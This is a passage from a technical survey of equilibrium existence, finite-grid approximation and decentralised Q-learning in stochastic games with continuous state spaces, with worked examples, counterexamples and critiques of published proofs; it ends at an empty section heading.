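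Exact equilibria exist much more generally if policies may depend on the whole past. Mertens and Parthasarathy (1987) proved this for discounted games whose transitions are continuous in the actions in total variation, and Nowak reports a later simplification by Solan. In a stationary equilibrium, one function $v$ must give both the current and the continuation payoffs. Players with memory can switch between value functions depending on what has happened, as long as each is an equilibrium payoff of the one-shot game with the next one as continuation. In Levy's bit-string game, two value functions are enough, one for an even and one for an odd number of deleted −1 bits. The general theorem does not bound how much memory the players need, and an agent that learned a separate action for every possible history would have more to learn with every round.

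### The conditions compared

All rows cover discounted games, with bounded rewards unless otherwise noted. "Densities" means both the absolute continuity condition and total variation continuity in the actions.

| Condition | Equilibrium that exists | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Densities and a public signal in each round | stationary, correlated by the signal | Nowak and Raghavan |
| Densities and observed noise that the past affects only through the rest of the new state | stationary Nash | Duggan |
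| Finitely many actions, atomless transitions that do not depend on the state | stationary Nash | Parthasarathy and Sinha |
| Densities with a decomposable coarser transition kernel | stationary Nash | He and Sun |
| Densities, additive rewards and transitions | stationary Nash | Himmelberg and colleagues |
| Densities only | stationary ε-equilibrium, every ε > 0 | Nowak (1985), Jaśkiewicz and Nowak |
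| Finite horizon | exact, depends on the date | Rieder |
| Total variation continuity in the actions | exact, depends on the past | Mertens and Parthasarathy |
| Countably many states | stationary Nash | Parthasarathy, Federgruen |
| Countably many states, unbounded costs with limited growth | stationary Nash for a given starting distribution | Jaśkiewicz and Nowak |
| Two players, zero-sum, finitely many actions | stationary optimal policies | Shapley's contraction |

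## Replacing a continuous game by a finite one

The fixed-point proofs give no way to compute an equilibrium. A more practical approach divides the state space into finitely many cells, solves the resulting finite game, and uses its equilibrium in the original game. Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024) give an explicit construction in *Existence of ǫ-Nash Equilibria in Nonzero-Sum Borel Stochastic Games*, which they later revised under the title *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces*. Their construction extends a method for single-agent problems. *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives explicit convergence rates for that method on compact state spaces.

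### The construction

Suppose that the state space and all action sets are compact, and fix a number $\delta>0$. Choose a finite set of states such that every state lies within $\delta$ of one of them (a $\delta$-net), and assign every state to the nearest net point. The states with the same net point form a cell, and no cell has a diameter above $2\delta$. Choose finite sets of actions in the same way. Finally, choose a probability distribution $\nu_C$ on each cell $C$ as averaging weights. The finite game has the cells as its states, with rewards and transitions

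$$\hat r_i(C,a)=\int_C r_i(x,a)\,\nu_C(dx),\qquad \hat P(C'\mid C,a)=\int_C P(C'\mid x,a)\,\nu_C(dx).$$

The finite game has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem. The players extend it to the original game by finding the cell that contains the current state and playing their equilibrium strategies for that cell.

The theorems hold for any weights, including a point mass on one representative state per cell. The finite game is in effect the original game, except that the players see only the cell and the position within the cell is redrawn at random in every round.

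### A fishing game with two cells

Two boats share a lake with fish stock $x$ between 0 and 1. In each round, each boat fishes or waits. A boat that fishes catches a third of the stock at a cost of 0.1, so it earns $x/3-0.1$, and a boat that waits earns nothing. If $k$ boats fish, they leave $y=x(1-k/3)$, and the next stock is uniform on the interval from $y/2$ to $(y+1)/2$. The discount factor is 0.8.

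We divide the lake's states into Low, for $x<1/2$, and High, for $x\ge1/2$, and weight the states in each cell uniformly. The next stock is High with probability exactly $y$, so to build the finite game we only need the average of $x$ in each cell, which is 1/4 in Low and 3/4 in High.

| Cell | Reward for fishing | Next stock High, no boat fishing | One boat | Two boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.017 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
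| High | 0.15 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

It is an equilibrium for both boats to fish in High and wait in Low. With these policies Low is worth 0.15 to each boat and High is worth 0.30. A boat that waited once in High would get $0.8\,(0.15+0.15/2)=0.18$ instead of 0.30, and a boat that fished once in Low would get about 0.12 instead of 0.15.

In the original game, the extended policy is to fish whenever $x\ge1/2$. Under this policy, the true value to each boat is about 0.128 at a stock just below 1/2 and about 0.082 at an empty lake, so the finite game's 0.15 is too optimistic. One reason is that the finite game treats a High stock as 0.75 on average, whereas in the lake the stock never exceeds 2/3 right after both boats have fished. The policy is also not an equilibrium, because at a stock just below 1/2 a boat gains about 0.048 by fishing once and then returning to the policy. Fishing is already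 worthwhile from a stock of about 0.33, but two cells are too coarse to place the threshold there.

### What the theorems state

Both versions of the paper assume compact state and action spaces, rewards that are continuous in the state and the joint action, and a setwise continuous transition kernel. The original version also assumes a condition linking the kernel to the size of the cells, but the revision drops it.

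By the original theorem for finite-horizon games, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta(\varepsilon)$ such that the extended policies form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium whenever $\delta\le\delta(\varepsilon)$. The policies depend on the date, and after any history no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. The same holds for discounted games with stationary policies. One value of $\delta$ works for all starting states.

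The revision states convergence separately for each starting state, so the required $\delta$ may depend on where play begins. This is weaker than the usual ε-equilibrium, which bounds the gain from deviating at every starting state at once. It would still be enough if the starting state came from a fixed distribution, because the gains are bounded, and so if they go to zero at every state, their average does too.

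### The step that needs a limit

The proof fixes one player and lets the others use their extended policies. It compares the player's value in the finite game with two values in the original game, that of the player's own extended policy and that of the player's best reply. Because the finite policies form an equilibrium, the player's value in the finite game is also the best-reply value in that game. If it is close to both values in the original game, the player can gain little there by deviating.

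Saldi and colleagues prove this closeness by induction. In the finite-horizon case the induction runs backwards from the last round, and in the discounted case it runs over the steps of value iteration. Each step adds errors from rounding actions and from treating all states in a cell alike. The errors in rewards vanish as $\delta\to0$, because continuous functions on a compact set are uniformly continuous. The errors in future values are harder to control. If $x$ and $z$ lie in the same cell, and $v_\delta$ is the player's value in the finite game at the next step, the proof must bound

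$$\Big|\int v_\delta\,dP(\cdot\mid x,a)-\int v_\delta\,dP(\cdot\mid z,a)\Big| .$$

The revision relies on the lemma about converging value functions, which requires convergence at every state. But $v_\delta$ comes from an equilibrium of a finite game that changes with $\delta$. These games can have several equilibria, and a solver may find very different ones on successive grids. The functions $v_\delta$ may therefore have no convergent subsequence, as with the ever finer stripes of Red and Blue. The written proof does not cover this case.

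A jointly setwise continuous kernel has a common reference measure, so there is always a subsequence whose averages over every fixed set of states converge. But the lemma is false for this weaker kind of limit, and the following game shows that the conclusion about fine grids can also fail.

### A game in which fine grids mislead

The game starts at a gate. The gate states are $0$ and the numbers $4^{-n}$ for $n=1,2,\dots$, so they form a compact set. Row either stops, earning 1.75 and ending the game, or continues to a field, whose states are the points of $[2,3]$. There the two players play the earlier 2×2 game once, and then the whole game ends. In the 2×2 game, (Top, Left) gives Row 2 and Column 1, (Bottom, Right) gives Row 1 and Column 2, and the other outcomes give both players 0. We divide these payoffs by $\gamma$ so that their discounted values at the gate equal the amounts above.

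From gate state 0, the field state is uniform on the whole field. From gate state $4^{-n}$, if the field is cut into $2^n$ equal stripes, the field state is uniform on the odd-numbered ones. As $n$ grows, the probability of each measurable set converges to its probability under the uniform distribution on the whole field, so the kernel is setwise continuous. The rewards are continuous, and each player has two actions.

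Now let the cells have width $2^{-n}$, so that each field cell is one stripe. The gate states 0 and $4^{-n}$ are less than $2^{-n}$ apart and share a cell. In the finite game, playing (Top, Left) on odd stripes and (Bottom, Right) on even ones is an equilibrium in the field. Going on is then worth 2 to Row from $4^{-n}$, which leads only to odd stripes, but 1.5 from 0.

Suppose the representative state of the shared cell is $4^{-n}$. Row's equilibrium action there is to go on. In the original game, starting from gate state 0, Row then earns 1.5 but could have earned 1.75 by stopping. The gain from deviating at this state is 0.25 for every $n$, however fine the cells, so convergence for each starting state fails too.

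If the representative state is 0 instead, Row stops in the shared cell. Stopping is right at 0 but wrong at $4^{-n}$, where going on would earn 2. Each fixed gate state $4^{-k}$ eventually gets its own cell, and the field pattern becomes much finer than the stripes Row can reach from there, so the gain at that state goes to zero. But the largest gain over all starting states stays at 0.25. With other weights, Row can still gain at least 0.125 at 0 or at $4^{-n}$, whatever mixture it uses.

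This game does have a simple stationary equilibrium, in which the players always choose (Top, Left) in the field and Row always goes on. More generally, because setwise continuous kernels have a common reference measure, Nowak's 1985 theorem guarantees stationary near-equilibria when the action sets are finite. But arbitrarily fine finite games can have equilibria that are not near-equilibria of the original game. With a continuum of actions, Nowak's theorem requires total variation continuity in the actions, so neither it nor the written proof settles whether setwise continuity is enough for near-equilibria to exist.

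### What stronger continuity secures

Total variation continuity closes the gap, because for every measurable function $v$ bounded by $K$,

$$\Big|\int v\,dP(\cdot\mid x,a)-\int v\,dP(\cdot\mid z,b)\Big|\le K\,\|P(\cdot\mid x,a)-P(\cdot\mid z,b)\|_{TV}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the choice of $v$. On a compact space it tends to zero uniformly as the two state-action pairs approach each other, so the value functions need not converge as the grid is refined. Nowak uses the same bound to prove that correlated equilibria exist, and in that proof the value functions converge only on average.

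It also gives an error estimate. Suppose that the action sets are finite and rewards lie in an interval of length $R$. Within any cell, let rewards vary by at most $e_r$ and next-state distributions by at most $e_P$ in total variation. The true value of any policy then differs from its value in the averaged game by at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(e_r+\frac{\gamma R\,e_P}{2(1-\gamma)}\big)$. A player who deviates from the extended equilibrium can therefore gain at most

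$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(e_r+\frac{\gamma R\,e_P}{2(1-\gamma)}\Big).$$

In the fishing game with cells of width $h$, $R=1/3$, $e_r\le h/3$ and $e_P\le 2h$, so the bound is about $16.7\,h$. It guarantees an error below 0.1 with 167 cells. With two cells the bound is 8.3, which is more than any boat could earn. The bound is pessimistic partly because it assumes that the worst error in any cell occurs in every round.

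The original version of the paper assumes slightly less than total variation continuity. For a given grid, record only the probability that the next state falls in each cell. Under setwise continuity this list of probabilities varies continuously with the state and the actions, because it involves finitely many sets. Let $\omega_\delta(r)$ be the most it can change, in total variation, between state-action pairs at distance at most $r$. The extra assumption is that $\omega_\delta(2\delta)\to0$. Each step of the induction then adds an error of at most a constant times $\omega_\delta(2\delta)$, whether or not the value functions converge. (In the discounted case, the constant in the proof should be larger by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which matters for a rate but not for the limit.)

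Whether this assumption holds depends on the scale of the patterns in the transitions relative to the distance between the states that produce them. The game with the gate violates it, since cells can be too coarse to separate $4^{-n}$ from 0 but fine enough to resolve stripes of width $2^{-n}$. If the same stripes instead came from gate state $1/n$, cells of width about $\delta$ would resolve them only when $1/n$ is much larger than $\delta$. The assumption would then hold, although the total variation distance between the next-state distributions from $1/n$ and from 0 would still be 1 for every $n$.

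### Zero-sum and team games

Weak continuity is enough for zero-sum games because their value $v$ is a single continuous function that does not depend on the grid or on which equilibrium the players choose. Let $g(x,a,b)=r(x,a,b)+\gamma\int v\,dP(\cdot\mid x,a,b)$ be the entries of Shapley's matrix game at state $x$, and let $\eta$ be the most that any entry varies within a cell. Weak continuity makes $g$ continuous, so on a compact space $\eta\to0$ as the grid gets finer.

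When the action sets are finite, Shapley's operators for the finite game and the true game, both applied to $v$, differ by at most $\eta$. Both operators are contractions, so the value of the finite game differs from $v$ by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. If Row uses its optimal mix from the finite game, it falls short of optimal in each true matrix game by at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$. By the telescoping sum from Shapley's proof, Row's total is at least $v-2\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$ from every starting state. Column has the corresponding guarantee. The argument does not require the value of a best reply to be continuous.

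The same calculation works for a team with one shared reward if a maximum replaces the matrix value and the members use a joint policy that is optimal in the finite game. A finite team game can also have equilibria with lower values. The calculation does not cover these because their values may change from one grid to the next, as in general-sum games.

General-sum games have no such fixed function $v$, and under weak continuity alone the method can fail. If we group the states of Levy's bit-string game by their first $k$ bits and average over the remaining bits as fair coin flips, we get a finite game in which every shift brings in a fresh random bit at position $k$. This game has a stationary equilibrium for every $k$, but extending that equilibrium to the original game never gives policies within 0.001 of an equilibrium, because no stationary policies are that close.

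### Unbounded state spaces

If the state space is locally compact but not compact, like $\mathbb{R}^d$, Saldi and colleagues first choose compact sets $K_1\subset K_2\subset\dots$ that together cover the space. The $n$-th approximation merges all states outside $K_n$ into one pseudo-state. Its rewards and transitions are averages over the outside region, with weights that one can again choose freely. The players then divide $K_n$ into cells as before. Rewards must be bounded.

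No such approximation can be good from all starting states at once. Suppose the state is a real number $x$, a player earns $\tanh x$ for choosing Right and $-\tanh x$ for choosing Left, and the actions do not affect the next state. The pseudo-state contains both very large positive and very large negative numbers, so the player must act the same way at both extremes. However large $K_n$ is, the player therefore loses at least about 1 in the first round, compared with the best action, from starting states far out on at least one side.

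The guarantee therefore has to restrict the starting states. The revised paper states it for each starting state. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* gives a stronger form, in which one approximation works for all starting states in a given compact set. This stronger form is justified when the noise is Gaussian and the dynamics are continuous. Because of discounting, rounds beyond some horizon $H$ hardly matter. Since the transitions are continuous and the action sets are compact, play that starts in a compact set stays inside a larger compact set for $H$ rounds with probability close to 1, whatever the players do. The transitions are uniformly continuous in total variation on that larger set, so the error estimate for compact spaces applies there, and the small probability of leaving the set adds little to the error.

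In the benchmark from that paper, each agent has a one-dimensional state that moves to $\tanh(s+0.5a)$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. After the first round, each coordinate falls outside $[-1.4,1.4]$ with a probability of about 3 in 100,000 per round. A box of that size therefore covers almost all of play, and the noise determines how fine the cells must be.

### Whitt's theorem

Whitt gave the first approximation theorem of this kind in *Representation and Approximation of Noncooperative Sequential Games* (1980). According to Nowak, Whitt assumed uniformly continuous payoffs and transitions, approximated a discounted game on a separable state space by games with countably many states, and obtained stationary ε-equilibria. Later authors extended the result to some games with long-run average payoffs.

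Saldi and colleagues describe Whitt's condition on the transitions as a uniform version of total variation convergence, which is stricter than their own. They add that Whitt does not construct the approximating games explicitly, because he uses abstract monotone contraction operators. On a compact space, though, total variation continuity is automatically uniform, so repairing the revised proof by assuming it would give an existence result for compact games close to Whitt's. The main addition is the explicit finite game, together with the extension to unbounded spaces and the original version's weaker condition on the grid.

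Nowak's 1985 theorem requires no continuity in the state, but its approximating games generally have countably many states, so it does not produce a finite game. These states come from an abstract property of the space of densities.

### The number of cells

A grid with ten cells per axis has $10^d$ cells when the state has $d$ coordinates. Two vehicles in a plane, each with a position and a velocity, have a joint state with eight coordinates, so the grid has 100 million cells. A full table of transition probabilities would need $10^{16}$ entries for every joint action. In many games each agent adds its own coordinates to the state, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of agents.

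Ten cells per axis are also often too few. When rewards and transitions vary smoothly, halving the cell width roughly halves the error bound, but it multiplies the number of cells by $2^d$ for a $d$-dimensional state. In the fishing game, 167 cells guarantee an error of at most 0.1. The same resolution per axis would require 4.7 million cells for a three-dimensional state.

Small noise makes this worse, because the total variation bound for Gaussian noise is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. In the benchmark with $\sigma=0.1$, cells of width 0.1 allow a change of 0.8 in each coordinate, out of a maximum of 2, which is too large to give a useful bound. Cells of width 0.01 reduce the change to 0.08, but the box $[-1.4,1.4]$ then needs 280 cells per axis, or about 22 million cells in total for three agents.

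The players must then find an equilibrium of the finite game. Finding even an approximate one is PPAD-hard for general-sum games, so a large number of cells is a more serious obstacle than in a single-agent problem, where dynamic programming takes time polynomial in the number of cells. If a solver returns only an approximate equilibrium, its error adds to the error from dividing the state space into cells.

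All of these theorems assume that the players already know the game. Computing $\hat r_i$ and $\hat P$ requires integrating the true rewards and transition probabilities over every cell, so *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* classes the result as one for known transitions. The result is not a learning guarantee. Agents that keep a table over cells and update it from experience never observe the finite game, because in the real game the position within a cell carries over from one round to the next.

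## Independent Q-learning on a quantised state

Q-learning on cells needs a separate convergence proof because the sequence of visited cells is not a Markov chain. The next cell depends on where the state lies within the current cell, and the earlier cells contain information about that position. Kara and colleagues give a proof for a single agent. Altabaa and colleagues use it to extend a multi-agent algorithm from finite to continuous state spaces.

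### One learner

Let $C(x)$ be the cell that contains state $x$. When the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $x_t$, earns $r_t$ and lands in $x_{t+1}$, it updates one entry of a finite table:

$$Q(C(x_t),a_t)\leftarrow Q(C(x_t),a_t)+\alpha_t\Big[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(C(x_{t+1}),a')-Q(C(x_t),a_t)\Big].$$

This is ordinary Q-learning with cells in place of states. The step size $\alpha_t$ is about one over the number of visits so far to the Q-table entry being updated.

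Kara and colleagues treat the cell as a partial observation of the true state, which lets them apply an earlier theorem on Q-learning with partial observations. Under the recurrence conditions from earlier, the table converges with probability one to the optimal values of a finite problem like those in the previous section. Let $\mu$ be the invariant distribution of the state under the agent's exploration policy. The averaging weights in cell $C$ are

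$$\nu_C(A)=\frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(C)}\qquad\text{for } A\subset C .$$

This is because each entry averages over many visits, and in the long run the agent's positions in $C$ have distribution $\nu_C$.

The weights, and so the learned values, depend on how the agent explores. In the fishing game, suppose both boats toss a fair coin in every round to decide whether to fish, and one of them learns from the results. The stock is then High in a quarter of rounds. Its average is 7/12 within High and 11/36 within Low, whereas uniform weights would give 3/4 and 1/4. The learner's table converges to a value of 0.196 in High and 0.099 in Low, compared with 0.317 and 0.144 with uniform weights. With either set of weights, the greedy policy, which picks the action with the largest entry, is to fish in High and wait in Low.

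Continuity matters only for how well the greedy policy does in the original problem. Kara and colleagues prove three results of this kind:

- If the kernel is weakly continuous and the rewards are bounded and continuous, the loss goes to zero as the cells shrink, uniformly over starting states in any compact set. The theorem gives no rate.
- If rewards and next-state distributions are Lipschitz in the state, with distributions compared in total variation, the loss is at most a constant times a discounted sum of expected distances between the state and the other points of its cell. The agent can therefore afford large cells in regions that it rarely visits.
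- On a compact space, it is enough that next-state distributions are Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. With Lipschitz constants $L_r$ for rewards and $L_P$ for transitions, $\gamma L_P<1$ and cells of diameter at most $h$, the loss is at most $2L_r h/\big((1-\gamma)^2(1-\gamma L_P)\big)$.

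For the learning boat, $L_r=1/3$ and $L_P=1/2$, so the Wasserstein bound is about $28h$. This bound would stay the same if the next stock were always the midpoint of its interval, but the total variation bound would then be useless, because next-state distributions from different stocks would not overlap.

### Exploration phases

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divide time into exploration phases so that each learner faces a stationary problem. All agents know when the phases begin and end. During a phase, each agent keeps its deterministic baseline policy fixed, but takes a random action with small probability $\rho$. Each agent's Q-table therefore approaches the correct values against the others' current behaviour.

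At the end of the phase, each agent lists the policies whose chosen action in every state has a table entry within $\delta$ of the best one. If its baseline is on the list, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it keeps the baseline with probability $\lambda$, which Arslan and Yüksel call inertia, and switches to a random policy from the list with probability $1-\lambda$. Each agent then resets its table.

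Their theorem covers finite games that are weakly acyclic under deterministic policies and in which some sequence of joint actions leads from any state to any other. It also requires $\rho$ and $\delta$ to be positive but small enough for the game. If the phases are long enough, then from some phase onward the baseline policies in each phase form an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If the phase lengths grow without limit, this probability goes to one. If they grow fast enough, the policies almost surely reach an equilibrium and stay there.

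### The algorithm for continuous states

Altabaa and colleagues combine exploration phases with quantised Q-learning. Each agent $i$ does the following.

1. Before play starts, it divides the state space into finitely many cells. Other agents may use different cells.
2. In each round of a phase, it finds the cell that contains the current state. It plays its baseline action for that cell with probability $1-\rho_i$ and a uniformly random action otherwise.
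3. It observes its own reward and the next state, and updates the entry for its cell and action.
4. At the end of the phase, it lists the policies that choose, in every cell, an action within $\delta_i$ of the best entry.
5. It keeps its baseline if that is on the list and otherwise switches to a policy from the list.
6. It resets its table and starts the next phase.

This version has no inertia. Its stated aim is for each agent to respond well to the environment it has just seen, whether or not the group reaches an equilibrium.

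Their main theorem assumes the earlier recurrence conditions, a weakly continuous kernel and bounded continuous rewards. Under these assumptions, for every $\varepsilon>0$, if the phases are long enough, each agent's table at the end of any phase is within $\varepsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Also, for every $\eta>0$, agent $i$ has a partition fine enough that the greedy policy of the limiting table is within $\eta$ of optimal against the others' current policies.

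For the first conclusion, the existence of a common phase length remains open on unbounded state spaces, because each phase starts in the state where the last one ended. If a phase begins with a queue of 10,000 customers, the agents collect no data about short queues for a long time. Altabaa and colleagues infer a common phase length from almost sure convergence without discussing the starting state.

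### Borders between the other agents' cells

The second conclusion lacks a valid proof because, as shown earlier, the other agents' policies jump at the borders of their cells. A suitable partition always exists, even without continuity. If the agent groups states whose optimal action values differ by at most $\eta$, the greedy policy loses at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$. But the agent would already have to know the solution to choose this partition.

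Small cells do not guarantee a small loss from every starting state. In the earlier game, Row earns 1 for matching Column, and Column switches actions at $1/2$. If Column explores 10% of the time and $1/2$ lies inside one of Row's cells, Row loses 0.9 in the part of the cell on one side of $1/2$, however narrow the cell is. Such states become rare as the cells shrink, so the average loss goes to zero, but the largest loss over starting states does not.

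If all agents use the same partition, no agent's partition splits another agent's cells. Under total variation continuity, the error estimate from the previous section then applies to each learner, regardless of the other agents' policies and the weights that exploration produces.

Weak continuity of the kernel is not enough even with a shared partition, as the following game shows. The state consists of a number $z$ in $[0,1]$ and Row's previous action. With probability 0.9 the next $z$ is $1-|2z-1|$, and otherwise it is drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. Row earns 1 whenever its previous action equals Column's current action. Column always earns 0. The kernel is weakly continuous, the rewards are continuous, and play returns to every cell.

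Suppose both players divide the range of $z$ into $2^k$ equal cells, and Column alternates between Left and Right from one cell to the next. The map $1-|2z-1|$ stretches every cell over two neighbouring cells, in which Column plays different actions. Row's cell therefore contains no information about Column's next action, so both of Row's actions have the same value in its limiting table. Column's table contains only zeros. Once the tables are accurate, play has settled because neither player has a reason to change its policy.

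Row nevertheless matches Column in only half of all rounds. If its cells were half as wide, it would match in 95% of them, exploration aside. With $\gamma=0.9$, this difference lowers Row's discounted return by about 4 on average over starting states, for every $k$. The loss disappears if Row refines its cells while Column's stay fixed, but remains if both refine theirs together.

### Policy updates as a Markov chain

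With finitely many cells and actions, there are finitely many deterministic joint policies and therefore finitely many limiting tables. Across these tables, there is a smallest positive gap between two entries for the same cell. If $\delta_i$ is below this gap and the phases are long enough, each agent's list of near-best policies almost always equals its true list of best replies. The next joint policy then depends only on the current one and on the agents' independent random choices, so the joint policies form a Markov chain. Finer cells can shrink this gap, and the phases must then be longer.

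Altabaa and colleagues analyse this chain for any rule by which a dissatisfied agent picks its next policy. A joint policy that no agent moves away from is an absorbing state, which they call a subjective equilibrium because each agent judges its policy by its own Q-table over its own cells.

Suppose that from every joint policy the chain can reach an absorbing one. List the other joint policies, the transient ones, first. The transition matrix is then

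$$P=\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf Q&\mathbf R\\ 0&I\end{bmatrix},$$

where the matrix $\mathbf Q$ (not to be confused with a Q-table) contains the probabilities of moving between transient policies and $\mathbf R$ those of moving from a transient to an absorbing policy. Let $B_{ij}$ be the probability that play starting at transient policy $i$ ends at absorbing policy $j$. The chain either moves to $j$ at once or moves to another transient policy and continues from there, so $B=\mathbf R+\mathbf Q B$, and hence

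$$B=(I-\mathbf Q)^{-1}\mathbf R .$$

The inverse exists because the chain eventually leaves the transient policies, so the powers of $\mathbf Q$ go to zero. The expected numbers of updates until absorption are the entries of $(I-\mathbf Q)^{-1}\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones.

The common-reward game with two states shows how this works. Only the actions in state 1 matter, and the absorbing policies are (Top, Left), worth 8, and (Bottom, Right), worth 16/3. From either of the other two joint policies, both players want to switch. Suppose Row skips an update with probability 0.25 and Column with probability 0.75. With the transient policies in the order (Top, Right), (Bottom, Left) and the absorbing ones in the order (Top, Left), (Bottom, Right),

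$$\mathbf Q=\begin{bmatrix}0.1875&0.1875\\0.1875&0.1875\end{bmatrix},\qquad \mathbf R=\begin{bmatrix}0.0625&0.5625\\0.5625&0.0625\end{bmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{bmatrix}0.25&0.75\\0.75&0.25\end{bmatrix}.$$

From (Top, Right), play ends at the worse equilibrium three times out of four, because Row usually switches first. Altabaa and colleagues point out that in some teams the chance of reaching the best joint policy is arbitrarily small unless the agents start there.

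Without inertia, neither player ever skips an update, so both switch every time and the chain alternates between (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left) forever. The matrix $I-\mathbf Q$ then has no inverse.

The real algorithm follows the chain only approximately. If the chance of a wrong list in any one phase is at most $e$, then $K$ consecutive phases are all error-free with probability at least $1-Ke$. Altabaa and colleagues therefore prove that the formula is accurate for any fixed large number of phases, provided the phases are long enough for that number. With phases of constant length, an error can eventually push the agents out of an equilibrium, and they may settle at a different one.

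### Weakly acyclic games

Absorption requires a path of updates from every joint policy to an equilibrium, and weakly acyclic games have such paths. In Arslan and Yüksel's definition, all policies along a path are deterministic and every move is a strict best reply, meaning a best reply that raises the moving player's value from at least one starting state. Best replies can still cycle in such a game, as long as every cycle has an exit. Inertia matters here because it leaves a positive chance that only one player changes policy in an update.

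Finite-state teams are weakly acyclic because each strict best reply raises the shared value in at least one state and lowers it in none, so no joint policy can recur. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023), which studies a later version of the algorithm without common update times, also lists finite-state potential games as weakly acyclic.

Arslan and Yüksel extend the class in two ways. First, they let several players move at once. In one of their examples, a one-shot game with three players, no sequence of single moves leads from certain joint actions to the equilibrium, but two simultaneous moves followed by a single move do. Second, they give an algorithm that compares the baseline policy with one randomly chosen alternative in each phase and adopts the alternative if it is better. This algorithm needs a second table, but it can escape cycles of best replies by moving through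 policies that are improvements without being best replies.

*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out that a game of common interest, in which all players agree on the best outcome, need not be weakly acyclic. For example, take matching pennies with stakes of 1 and give each player a third action, Join. If both join, each earns 10, and if only one does, each loses 2. Both players do best when both join, but a player whose opponent has not joined does better by playing heads or tails, so best replies cycle.

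### Satisficing paths

The players in this game could escape if the loser at matching pennies tried Join even though it is not a best reply. The opponent's best reply would then be to join as well. In *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) study ε-satisficing paths, which allow such moves. Every player within ε of a best reply keeps its policy, and every other player may switch to any policy. The three authors ask which games have such a path from every joint policy to an ε-equilibrium.

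They prove that it does in symmetric games with finitely many states and any number of players. In a symmetric game, permuting the players' actions permutes their rewards in the same way and leaves the transitions unchanged, so players with identical policies are either all satisfied or all dissatisfied. The proof starts with a group of players who share a policy and makes it grow:

- If the group is satisfied but someone outside it is not, a dissatisfied outsider copies the group's policy.
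- If the group is dissatisfied, all its members copy an outsider.

This continues until play reaches an ε-equilibrium or all players use the same policy and are dissatisfied. In the second case, they can all switch to an ε-equilibrium together.

They also prove it for every two-player game with finitely many states and ε > 0. The only hard case is when one player is satisfied and the other is not. If the dissatisfied player can switch to a policy that leaves both players dissatisfied, both are then free to jump to an equilibrium. If it cannot, it moves gradually towards a best reply and stops at the first policy that satisfies it. The other player was satisfied at every earlier policy, so by continuity it is satisfied there too.

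*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to all finite one-shot games with any number of players, if the players can use mixed strategies. At each step of the path it constructs, the dissatisfied players change strategies so that they stay dissatisfied and at least one more player becomes dissatisfied. When no such step is possible, the dissatisfied players can reach an equilibrium in one move while the others keep their strategies. Because the theorem covers one-shot games, it does not settle the question for general stochastic games with three or more players.

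A learning algorithm can use these paths by searching at random. Suppose the agents choose from a finite set of policies, and from every joint policy in that set some satisficing path within the set leads to an ε-equilibrium. If every dissatisfied agent tries each of its policies with positive probability, the probability that play has reached an ε-equilibrium and stays there goes to one. In symmetric games, the growing-group argument works in any finite policy set that is the same for all players and contains an ε-equilibrium. The argument for two-player games does not carry over to finite sets, because it changes a policy continuously.

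Finite policy sets can lack such paths. One example is the game with Join, changed so that a player whose opponent joins earns the same from all three actions. Both joining is still the only pure equilibrium. But when the loser at matching pennies tries Join, the opponent is now indifferent, and therefore satisfied, so it keeps its action and the two never join together. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives a three-by-three game in which four of the nine joint actions have no pure satisficing path to the only pure equilibrium, also because of indifference.

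### When play settles

Altabaa and colleagues prove that if the agents stop changing their policies, the joint policy is an ε-equilibrium, with ε going to zero as the cells get finer. An agent keeps its policy only if that policy is a best reply according to the agent's Q-table, and their main theorem implies that such a policy is nearly optimal. The result therefore has the same gap at the cell borders as the main theorem. In the game with the stretching map, for example, the agents stop changing their policies but ε does not shrink.

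With a shared partition and total variation continuity, the conclusion does hold at an explicit rate. Apart from estimation errors, no agent can gain more by deviating than the error estimate for cells plus $\delta_i/(1-\gamma)$, as long as the others keep exploring at their usual rates.

The result is conditional, and in many games learning never converges. In the zero-sum example with two states, deterministic best replies cycle forever. On a continuum of states, a stationary equilibrium may not exist, as Levy's games show. For learning that does not converge, *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium, a property of the whole path of policies. It reduces to the ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium in games with one state.

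Altabaa and colleagues name two classes of games in which their approach should lead to an equilibrium. One is team games in which the state is drawn independently each round. The actions then do not affect how often each state occurs, so the averaging weights never change. Each strict best reply by a single agent raises the team's expected reward, and these improvements must end because there are finitely many policies.

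Contrary to what the paper states, the algorithm needs a modification for these teams, because as printed it can cycle even in a team with a single state. If two agents earn 1 for choosing the same colour and start with different ones, both switch in every phase and never match. Letting each agent skip an update with positive probability solves this.

When a team's state depends on past actions, the weights change with the joint policy. An agent's Q-table may then show an improvement when the team's true value falls slightly. The argument that relies on rising rewards therefore fails, and a sequence of such updates could in principle return to the joint policy it started from.

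The other class is symmetric games. Here a random search over all stationary policies replaces best replies, and each agent stops searching once it is within ε of a best reply. All agents must use the same cells, and an ε-equilibrium, or at least a subjective one, must exist. The authors leave the proof for general state spaces to future work.

### A two-player team on the unit interval

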